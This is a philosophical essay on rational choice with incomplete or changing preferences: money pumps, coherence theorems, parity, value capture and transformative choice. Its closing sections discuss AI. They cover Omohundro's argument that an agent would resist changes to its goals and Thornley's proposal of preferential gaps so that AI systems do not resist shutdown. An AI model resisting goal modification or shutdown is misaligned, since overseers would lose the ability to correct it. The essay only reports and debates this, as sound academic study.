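2. If it accepts, he offers to change the plan from B to A−. The council doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

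A council that accepts both offers saves the church and pays a fee, when it could have saved the church and paid nothing, so it has followed a dominated strategy. But unlike the academic, who wanted every swap she made, the council could have refused either change without giving up anything it preferred. Gustafsson notes that this also makes the scheme a poor way to earn money, since the council may stop after the first change and leave the official with nothing.

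Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which cases like the ineffective grant reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that such cases need not cause a problem for rational choice, although some philosophers treat them as evidence of one, and that they arguably cause a problem only if the agent's preferences are complete.

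### Thornley's rule: remember what you turned down

Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent risks following a dominated strategy unless an observer can represent it as maximising expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems they cite shows this.

| Theorem | What it shows | Why it falls short |
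|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey | An agent that obeys certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
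| Complete class theorem | Any undominated policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money pump arguments do concern preferences, but their premises may be false. Thornley rejects the premise that an agent with unranked options will ignore what it has already turned down. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, a council that had given up A for B would refuse A− and save the wood. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

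Thornley argues that the rule never forces the agent to take an option it likes less, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose a council has turned down A and now has to choose between P and Q. The rule forbids P if P is worse than A. This forces the council to take a worse option only if Q is worse than P. But then, by transitivity, both are worse than A, and a council that looked ahead would never have given up A to choose between them.

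Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned a similar idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent rules out any available plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it likes exactly as much as one it has ruled out. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another plan available earlier. In the example, the council rules out A− at the start because A is better, and may then save either the church or the wood.

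Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule never ends up with a plan worse than one it could have had, provided it meets three conditions. Its strict preferences must not form a cycle, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Its preferences must also stay the same throughout, and it must know what choices and chance events lie ahead. If the agent chooses afresh at each step, the proof also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This extra condition isn't needed if the agent reasons backwards from the end. Petersen also shows that backward reasoning with a standard way of handling ties isn't enough, so the clause about earlier plans is needed.

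### A pump that uses caution

Gustafsson's second money pump for incomplete preferences doesn't depend on the council making an unlucky choice. The council has again adopted the plan that saves the church, and this time it knows that up to four offers are coming.

| Offer | If the council accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Church, one fee | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Church, two fees | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Wood, no fee | Offer 4 |
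| 4 | Wood, one fee | Church, no fee |

He adds a principle of precaution, under which an agent doesn't pass up a sure thing for a course that might end in something worse and can't end in anything better. At offer 4 the council might accept or refuse, because it can't rank the church against the wood with a fee. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave it with the wood with a fee, which is worse than the wood alone, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the wood. So it would accept the wood at offer 3. At offer 2 it would then be choosing between the church with two fees and the wood, and again might accept or refuse. So refusing offer 1 might leave it with the church with two fees, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the church with one fee. The council therefore accepts offer 1 and pays the fee, although it could have kept the church for nothing by refusing all four offers.

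Thornley's rule also blocks this money pump. A council that had refused to pay one fee would refuse to pay two, and a council that had refused the wood without a fee would refuse it with one. The council would end up with the church or the wood and pay nothing. If it knows this about itself, it has no reason to be cautious about the first offer.

Gustafsson excludes such rules by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Under this principle, once the council has given up the free church, that option is a sunk cost and should not affect what it does next. He accepts that his argument would fail without this principle, and later in the book he argues that agents who escape pumps by sticking to a plan face other problems. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on LessWrong, objects that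 the principle makes agents ignore their past choices. Attending to sunk costs is usually a mistake because it leads people to act against what they now prefer, but the council has no such preference to act against, so that complaint carries little weight here.

The case against incomplete preferences is weaker than the case against cyclic ones. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones. This also weakens the case for full transitivity, because Gustafsson's argument for it assumes completeness. For continuity, he offers only something close to a money pump.

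### Gaining by committing in advance

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with unranked options could do better, by its own standards, if it committed in advance to ranking them. The paper treats such an agent as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. Its example is two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
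|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David will get a few random offers to replace whatever pizza they have, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they can't rank anchovy against either of the other two. No utility function fits this pattern, because anchovy would have to score the same as both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni has to score higher than mushroom.

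Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They set the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each man's expected utility rises by 0.1. If both men give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because the members always have a reason to sign such a contract.

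They present this as a sketch and list several gaps in it. The argument assumes that the friends agree on how likely each offer is, and that they think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. Readers added that contracts can cost more than they bring in, and that some swaps are impossible. If one of the steps between two outcomes is somebody's death, no later trade can reverse it, and the gain from the contract may vanish.

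In a comment on the post, Thornley replied that the friends lose out only because they follow a short-sighted veto rule. He suggested another rule, which he called Caprice, that forbids a series of trades if another available series would be at least as good on every one of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. Friends who followed Caprice and foresaw an offer of pepperoni would accept anchovy to reach it, without needing a contract. If they didn't foresee the offer, they would never learn what they had missed, so the loss would give them no reason to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, but he doesn't think this shows that capable agents will complete their own.

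Even the designer gains from fixing the agent's choice in advance only if some traps are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. In the first trap, picking B would have led to an improved version of A. In the second, picking A would have led to an improved version of B. If the traps are equally likely, the agent's chance of following a dominated strategy is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 whatever p is, so fixing its choice doesn't help. If the first trap has a probability of 0.6, a designer who makes the agent always pick B reduces the chance to 0.4. To reduce it further, she has to make the agent look ahead.

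Wentworth answered that a far-sighted agent may still not know which offers will come, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley responded by treating each uncertain path as a gamble. Suppose taking anchovy brings a 50% chance of a later offer of pepperoni, which the agent would accept with probability p. Taking anchovy then gives the agent a 0.5p chance of ending up with pepperoni, and otherwise it keeps the anchovy. The agent can use Caprice to compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. This works in principle, but the agent must predict its own later choices and be able to rank gambles whose outcomes it can't rank.

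### Whether the rules fill in the gaps

Another objection is that these rules implicitly complete the agent's preferences. Each option the agent turns down adds a constraint on its later choices, and after enough choices it may behave as if it had ranked every option. Thornley agrees that this can happen, but only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which may take a long time or never happen.

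The question matters to both men because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that let people switch them off. A system with no preference about whether anyone presses its off button has no reason to spend resources influencing whether they do. If its preferential gaps filled in as it acted, it might gain one.

Wentworth made the same objection to Petersen's rule. As he understands it, the agent picks one plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. He thinks the rule therefore closes all the gaps in the agent's preferences at once rather than keeping them open.

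Petersen replies that what an agent picks differs from what it would be willing to pick. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but not which it will choose tomorrow. For options the agent didn't foresee, he proves a limit on how far the gaps in its preferences can close. If the options are sorted into groups so that the agent can rank everything within a group and nothing across groups, it will always choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are groups. This proof assumes transitive preferences and no chance events. For choices the agent foresees, he relies on a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

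Wentworth and Petersen seem to be answering different questions. As Wentworth says, anyone who watches one run of the agent can find a utility function that fits it, but someone who could run it many times from the same starting point might not. Offered A, B and A+ (a slightly better A), Petersen's agent would sometimes take A+ and sometimes B, but never A. A single utility function would have to score A+ and B equally, and A below both. An agent with that function would always take B when offered only A and B, but Petersen's agent sometimes takes A. A designer worried about what a machine will do after it starts may still care more about the single run.

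### The complete class theorem and a guessing game

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the only result in Thornley's list that links dominated strategies to expected utility. It concerns an agent that doesn't know the true state of the world, receives some evidence and then acts. In problems with finitely many states and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

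Imagine that the river can reach only two levels and the council has three plans, with these utilities:

| Plan | Low river | High river |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

Neither X nor Y beats Z at both levels. But Z never has the highest expected utility, because whatever the probabilities, either X or Y averages at least 5. The theorem still holds because the council can also toss a coin between X and Y, which is worth 5 at each level and so dominates Z. That comparison assumes the council already values an even chance of 10 or 0 at exactly 5. The theorem can therefore show that an undominated agent acts as if it had probabilities, but it assumes that the agent already has utilities.

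*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a 2023 post responding to Thornley, examines whether a similar result holds for longer games without that assumption. In these games, the player knows only which outcomes are better than others. The post conjectures that any strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated, then refutes this with an example game.

Somebody has hidden a whole number. The player can pass and get nothing, or play by counting up and stopping at a number she chooses. If she stops at the hidden number, she loses; otherwise, she wins. Winning is better than passing, and passing is better than losing, by unspecified amounts.

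Passing is undominated. Whatever number the player might choose, it could be the hidden one, and in that case passing would have been better. But passing doesn't maximise expected utility for any probabilities and utilities. Let G be the utility she gains by winning instead of passing, L the utility she forfeits by losing instead of passing, and ε the probability that the number she picks is the hidden one. The expected gain from playing is

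(1 − ε)G − εL = G − ε(G + L)

This is positive if ε is less than G/(G + L). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so for any limit above zero, some number has a probability below it. For example, if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, she needs a number with less than a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the hidden one, and such a number exists. An expected utility maximiser would therefore play.

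The example requires infinitely many numbers. With only 1,000 equally likely numbers, passing would maximise expected utility for a player for whom losing was more than 999 times as bad as winning was good. The post notes that the complete class theorem covers one-turn games, and leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

One reader objected that avoiding dominated strategies is too low a standard, because the player who passes turns down any bet she might lose, however favourable the odds. The post's author replied that calling the odds favourable assumes the probabilities whose existence is in question. That is a fair answer if the question is what can be proved. But most people would think a town foolish to reject every flood defence that had any chance of making things worse, even if its policy was undominated.

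### Several utility functions instead of one

An agent with incomplete preferences can be described mathematically by a set of utility functions instead of one. It prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives that option a higher value. For the council, one function might put a high value on the church and another on the wood. Both functions give A− a lower value than A because of the fee, so the council prefers A to A−. But they rank A and B differently, so the council has no preference between those two.

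In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that if incomplete preferences over lotteries satisfy the other main axioms, there is a utility function that never contradicts them. That function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't, so nobody can recover the agent's preferences from it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences exactly. The agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set. Evren (2012) points out that the set typically includes some functions that can score two lotteries equally although the agent strictly prefers one of them, and identifies the preferences for which a set without such functions exists. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, goes further and treats the whole family of functions as the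 agent's utility, with any one function as only a partial view of it.

Probabilities can come in sets too. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms, strengthens one other axiom, and obtains a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a simpler version with one utility function and many distributions, in which the agent prefers an option only if it does better under all of them. We can apply this to the original flood table by treating the millions as utilities. Suppose the council thinks the chance of a large rise is between 0.2 and 0.6, and that the other two cases are equally likely.

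| Option | Expected utility if the chance is 0.2 | Expected utility if the chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Levee | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Wall | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The levee beats doing nothing across the whole range, so the council can rule out doing nothing. It can't rank the levee against the wall, because the levee does better at one end of the range and the wall at the other.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare Bewley's rule with its opposite, which counts one option as at least as good as another if it does at least as well under at least one distribution in the set. The opposite rule ranks every pair, but it can violate transitivity. In the table, doing nothing is at least as good as the wall (at 0.2) and the wall is at least as good as the levee (at 0.6), yet no probability in the range makes doing nothing as good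 as the levee. A council that is unsure of the probabilities can therefore keep transitivity and give up completeness, or the reverse. Bewley's rule looks safer because money pumps work better against cycles than against gaps.

### Gambles on unranked outcomes

Francis and Gustafsson describe cases in which an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't seem to know how to gamble. In one, a person can't decide between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. An extra dollar a year doesn't settle it. A fair coin will decide her career, and she can choose between two gambles.

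| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives her the same chance of each career plus a dollar, so it looks better. But she won't prefer poetry with a dollar to law if the coin lands heads, or law with a dollar to poetry if it lands tails. Because she can be certain that she won't prefer its result to the plain gamble's, some philosophers conclude that she is free not to prefer the sweetened gamble.

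Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should prefer the sweetened gamble. She would surely be indifferent between a gamble that gives her law on heads and poison on tails and one that gives her the reverse, because law is better than poison in every way. The same goes for poetry and poison. If her preferences are transitive, and if she ignores any state in which two gambles have the same result, she must also be indifferent about which side of the coin brings law and which brings poetry. She is therefore indifferent to swapping the sides of the plain gamble, and once they are swapped, the sweetened gamble gives her a dollar more whichever way the coin lands. The sweetened gamble also ranks higher under the utility functions of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, because every function in the set averages the two careers in the same way and values the extra dollar.

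A careless way of handling gaps can bring back the cycles. Someone might ignore any state in which she can't rank the results, and choose by the states in which she can. Here are three gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lawyer + $1 | Poet | Lawyer |
| Second | Lawyer | Lawyer + $1 | Poet |
| Third | Poet | Lawyer | Lawyer + $1 |

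By this method, she prefers the first gamble to the second because of state 1, the second to the third because of state 2, and the third to the first because of state 3. Her preferences are now cyclic, even though all three gambles have exactly the same chances, so the dean can start charging her to swap one gamble for another.

Comparing final outcomes alone can also mislead. In another of their examples, someone chooses between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so she would take the job if she values every extra dollar as much as the last, and every extra day as much as the last. Yet she may be unable to rank the job against either package the coin toss could bring. Francis and Gustafsson doubt that incomplete preferences are rational, but their examples suggest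 that someone who has them can gamble sensibly by weighing pay and holidays separately, without fixing an exchange rate between the two.

### Which of the four readings the arguments support

These arguments are about whether an agent's aim must be representable. They make a good case against cyclic preferences, at least for anyone who accepts Gustafsson's view that a merely possible loss shows irrationality. They don't show that a single utility function must fit the agent's choices, because an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid dominated strategies if it looks ahead and remembers what it has turned down. A council may find this hard to keep up when its members change, but minutes of past meetings would serve the purpose without a metric.

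None of the arguments requires an aim to be explicit or measurable. The academic could escape the dean by dropping one of her three preferences, without writing anything down or putting a number on prestige. The arguments also don't require an aim to stay fixed, because both the pumps and the rules that block them assume that preferences stay the same during the trades. If a council gives up the church for the wood and then loses an election, and the new council pays to switch back, the town has paid a fee. But each council got what it preferred, and a money pump doesn't show which council's preferences should count.

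## Philosophical arguments about goals that are unclear or change

Money pumps work only on agents whose preferences stay the same while they trade. People often change what they want, and some philosophers think this can be part of choosing well. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means, not ends, as a doctor considers how to heal a patient but not whether to. Aurel Kolnai disputed this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). Someone torn between two jobs may know exactly what each would bring and still have to decide how much pay, free time or status should matter to her.

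John Dewey used the term "end-in-view" for a goal that guides what a person does now and that she may revise as she acts. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he compared it to a shooting target, which people set up to make the shooting they already did better and more interesting. Dewey also thought that nobody can judge what an end is worth without considering the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he used Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. A defender of utility functions can reply that the villagers failed to count the loss of the houses. It's harder to say what someone has failed to count if she doesn't yet know what she is aiming at.

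Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) explains how a vague aim can still guide a choice. A person specifies the aim by adding detail about what, when, how or with whom, so that whatever satisfies the detailed version also satisfies the original. For example, "have a career in which I solve hard problems and see my family" might specify "have a good career". "Earn as much as possible" doesn't, because someone could achieve it and still have a miserable career. The person chooses between specifications by how well they fit her other aims and beliefs.

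Suppose a graduate called Ana wants a good career, which she takes to mean one that pays well and earns respect. She joins a law firm and gets both, but after two years she is bored except when she trains new staff. She decides that a good career must involve teaching and moves to a school. She enjoys the lessons there but misses difficult cases, so she ends up teaching law at a college for less than her first salary. She has gone backwards by her original standard but done well by her current one. She never had a formula for a good career, but at each stage she could tell from her vague aim that something was missing.

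*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a similar process, which the philosopher Elijah Millgram calls practical induction. People try out the goals of a profession and treat interest as a sign that the goals suit them and boredom as a sign that they don't. Nguyen's own example is rock climbing. He began by trying to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most new climbers do, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to do them with as much control as he could, and went home happy.

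An economist might say that Ana had the same utility function all along and was only finding out which job scored highest on it. Both accounts fit her career, but they differ about Ana at 22. If the economist is right, careful enough questioning could in principle have revealed what she wanted before she tried anything.

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim reviews evidence that people may have no definite preferences for such questioning to reveal. In one experiment, students compared a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' vacation and a job paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most said they preferred the second. Later they were asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' vacation exactly as good as the first job. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first. Researchers have found such reversals in many settings, including real betting,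 and some conclude that people construct their preferences as they need them.

Kim concludes that rationality requires coherent preferences within a decision, but not one coherent set for a whole life. A complete set would have to cover every possible outcome in every detail, including owning a donkey in a blue hat, and no human can consider them all. The reversals are weaker evidence than this argument needs, because the students may have had a stable preference and expressed it badly in one of the two tasks. Someone who really traded jobs at both sets of prices could also lose money, as the academic did to her dean.

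### Options that are on a par

Ana's difficulty came partly from not knowing what the jobs were like. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that some choices stay hard even when ignorance isn't the problem. Her simplest case is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still isn't tastier than the sorbet. If the two had been equally good, the improvement would have made the pie better than the sorbet, as with the grant for the church. So the plain pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

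In the council's case, this pattern revealed a gap in its preferences. Chang's conclusion is about the value of the options themselves, which she calls "on a par".

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

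She thinks many career choices are like this. Law may offer someone financial security while philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and a higher salary or a corner office at the law firm needn't settle the choice.

Chang argues that the lack of a unit for measuring both options isn't what makes such choices hard. You can know that a lifetime achievement adds more to your well-being than a slice of pie without having a unit for either. This counts against the claim that agents need a metric, if a metric has to be measurable, since people can rank options and pick the best without measuring anything.

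Chang also denies that the options are impossible to compare, and has defended this elsewhere with what she calls the chaining argument. It concerns whether Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared for creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imagined bad painter, so those two are comparable. Talentlessi could then improve a little at a time until he matched Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

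Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, the chain of painters probably misleads us in the same way. If it's precise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against anyone who doubts it.

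Other philosophers, including John Broome, think vagueness explains the hard cases, so that there is no definite answer to which dessert is tastier. Chang replies that it would then be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how hard these choices are. But people can agonise over arbitrary choices too, so the feeling of difficulty is weak evidence for either side.

If Chang is right, no single score can represent the options correctly, because any two scores are either equal or unequal. Giving each option a range of scores doesn't help, as she proves in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*. But she doesn't advise people to leave their aims vague. She thinks someone facing two careers on a par can create a new reason by committing to some feature of one of them, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. The person then has a more definite aim, but couldn't have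 used it to make the choice, because they acquired it by choosing.

### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that may change the values people use to judge them. Her main example is having a first child. Paul argues that a woman who has never been a parent can't know what parenthood will be like for her, so she can't assign it a utility. Becoming a parent may also change what she cares about most, in which case she will judge the result by values she doesn't yet have.

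Here are some invented ratings, from 0 to 10, for a woman whose values will change only if she has a child.

| Whose values | Having a child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Hers now | 4 | 6 |
| Hers later, if she has a child | 9 | 2 |
| Hers later, if she stays childless | 4 | 6 |

If a woman's present values favour staying childless, but she will later be glad of her choice either way, asking her to choose the option she won't regret doesn't help.

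Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) defends using expected utility even when a choice may change the chooser's values. On this view, a woman deciding whether to have a child should give each of her selves a weight and average their ratings. Suppose her present self rates having a child 4 and her later self rates it 9, while both rate staying childless 6. If her present self has weight w and her later self 1 − w, having a child scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, so she should have the child if w is below 0.6. Even this choice can therefore have an explicit metric, but neither her present nor her later values determine w, and she also needs a common scale for the two sets of ratings.

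A prospective parent who doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her could ask other parents or read studies of their well-being, but Paul thinks such evidence is a poor guide to how one particular person will respond. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That question is about what they want now, so they still choose by a present standard, but they no longer need to forecast how good parenthood will be.

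### When a measure takes over

Ana's values changed in response to her experience. Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, is concerned with people whose values change because someone offers them a simpler version. He calls this value capture, and it has three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of a value, usually simplified, standardised or expressed in numbers.
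3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

Nguyen describes a couple who went on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. The couple wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

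Using a simple measure doesn't by itself count as capture. Nguyen says he could aim for a number of steps each day while wanting to feel good in his body. If he asks after a few months whether he feels better, and changes or drops the target if he doesn't, he is still acting on his richer idea of health. Capture can also happen without changing a person's stated values. An academic may still say she cares about truth and wisdom while judging every paper she writes by its citations.

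The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, its creators warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments became intensely concerned with their positions anyway, though no concrete reward depended on them. This differs from the familiar problem of people gaming a target to win a reward.

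Nguyen thinks better metrics wouldn't solve the problem, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, where a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor land, so only people with local knowledge could say how big one was. Acres were much easier for a distant official to administer, but the number of acres doesn't measure how many people the land will feed. Someone who adopts an institution's measure as her own value is adopting something designed for the official's purposes.

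In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen adds that metrics can hide that someone made a choice. Suppose a chocolate factory needs $1,000 now and will return $1,100 next year. If we value next year's money at 5% less than today's, the return is worth $1,045 and we should invest. If we value it at 20% less, the return is worth $880 and we shouldn't. We can't calculate which rate is correct. The figures for the town's flood defences also depend on a choice of rate, because they set present costs against future benefits.

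Nguyen now calls value capture "the new bad faith", after Jean-Paul Sartre's term for pretending that one has no choice. His main example is health. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, he thinks "healthy knees" means something different for different people. A sprinter may accept pain in old age for a chance at a medal, a climber may want knees that will survive falls at sixty, and someone else may care most about walking without pain. He trusts measurement most for things that stay the same across contexts, that a mechanical procedure can count and that involve no judgement of value, as in testing whether an antibiotic kills bacteria.

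An unsigned essay, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, replies that Nguyen looks for reflection at the wrong time. Someone may think carefully about her health before she buys a Fitbit, then follow the number so she doesn't have to think about it every day, just as some people always eat the same breakfast. According to the essay, this is harmless if she adopted the measure willingly and occasionally checks that her reasons still hold.

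Nguyen would call a person who makes those checks a controlled user of a proxy, so the disagreement is largely about how often people make them. He has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that aim. The essay accepts that people may be too lazy to reflect, but neither side counts how many people do reflect.

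Nguyen has a harder time explaining what is wrong with someone who has come to love counting steps, because she is doing well by her present values. He answers that people flourish when they adjust their values in response to interest and boredom. But he also says that a captured person can be wholehearted, energetic and motivated, and by this test she would have no reason to change. He could say instead that she has lost control over her values, but he is undecided about that argument because people get so many of their values from others. His argument is therefore strongest when people are unhappy, as with walkers who keep up their step counts while their knees hurt.

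### Holding a goal tightly for a short time

Nguyen is enthusiastic about scores in games. *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld, 2026) illustrates Nguyen's view with a losing chess player who finds an ingenious move that she would never have looked for without the rules. Players take on the explicit, fixed goal of winning, care about it intensely and drop it when the game ends.

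In *Fastidious vs. Relaxed Approaches to Goals*, the writer Brian Tomasik (2017) recalls that as a teenager he felt obliged to finish everything his teachers assigned. He later believed he could calculate the best way to reduce suffering, but he lost that confidence around 2009, when he decided that his moral values were partly arbitrary and that even what counts as conscious was up to us to define. He now usually makes up his plans as he goes along.

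He still sees a use for rigid promises, because when a promise allows no exceptions, he isn't constantly wondering whether he can break it just this once. But it also prevents him from changing course when he should, and he compares a long binding promise to driving home after throwing away the steering wheel. He therefore makes such promises only for short, easy things. One method is to promise to work on a hard task for ten minutes, then either stop or promise another ten.

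His account describes what suited one man, and the cases of the climbers and the couple with the Fitbits are just as particular. Such cases could at most refute the claim that nobody can choose rationally without a fixed, measurable aim. Even then, defenders of metrics can usually reply that the person had such an aim all along, as the economist said of Ana. Nguyen himself says that some climbers flourish when they pursue the difficulty scale that made him miserable.

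### Whether a capable agent would protect its goals

Writers on artificial intelligence have argued over whether highly capable machines would have fixed goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect an agent to protect whatever goals it has. Suppose an agent loves books, and an arsonist offers to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent judges the offer by its current goals and foresees that its altered self would destroy books, so it refuses. The same reasoning applies to almost any change of goals, because a future self with different goals will usually do less to achieve the present ones.

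Omohundro allows for exceptions, in which an agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals. For example, an agent might make itself want revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, if this would deter others from attacking it.

In a 2022 LessWrong post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned the assumption that an agent judges everything, including changes to itself, by one utility function. He calls this design a "wrapper-mind", in which one final goal sits outside all the machine's abilities and determines how it uses them. An agent must pursue many smaller goals skilfully to solve hard problems, but he sees no reason why it would also need a permanent outer goal. Humans, the most familiar capable agents, reconsider even their deepest aims.

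A defender could answer that an agent whose goals keep changing may one day acquire a goal that it then protects from change. If the chance of this is 1% each year, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That figure holds only if the agent can lock a goal in place and the yearly chance does not shrink. An agent that valued being able to change its mind might try to keep that chance low.

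The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that an agent has to state its goals in terms of concepts, which it may replace as it learns more. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes how an agent might come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, somewhat as physicists came to treat Newton's laws as a special case of Einstein's.

Suppose the town council has resolved to keep the riverside wood in its natural state, and then learns that monks planted it on a drained marsh 600 years ago. The council could go on protecting the trees or restore the marsh, and the resolution doesn't settle which. Omohundro's agent would want to carry its old goal over into its new concepts unchanged. But if the old goal fits two new ones equally well, the agent can't tell which one preserves it. This problem arises only when a discovery splits a concept that the goal relies on. If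 the council had resolved to keep the wood's 400 oaks alive, learning about the monks would not affect that goal.

### Whether a rule for changing goals is itself fixed

The best reply in defense of fixed goals is that nobody can revise a goal without a standard for judging the revision. If Ana gave up salary for teaching, she must have judged this an improvement by some standard, and that standard was her real goal. If she later revises that standard, she must be using a deeper one. Unless the series goes on forever, it ends in a standard she never revises.

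Sometimes goals change while the standard for choosing them stays fixed. A council may change its flood target every year but always choose the one its engineers expect to save the most lives per million spent. Nguyen's careful Fitbit user is similar if he keeps the same idea of health while he changes his daily goals. So is a program that adjusts its goals using a rule that its designer wrote and it can't alter. In each case we can state the standard in advance and name a revision it would rule out. The council, for example, would reject a target that cost the same but was expected to save fewer lives.

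In general, though, the reply draws the wrong conclusion from a true premise. Every revision may need some standard, but they need not all use the same one. Ana first judged jobs by pay and respect, until boredom led her to doubt that these were enough. Years later, she may accept a dull term of marking because she thinks her students deserve it, and so stop treating boredom as decisive. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared the growth of knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who always need some planks to stand on but may eventually replace every one.

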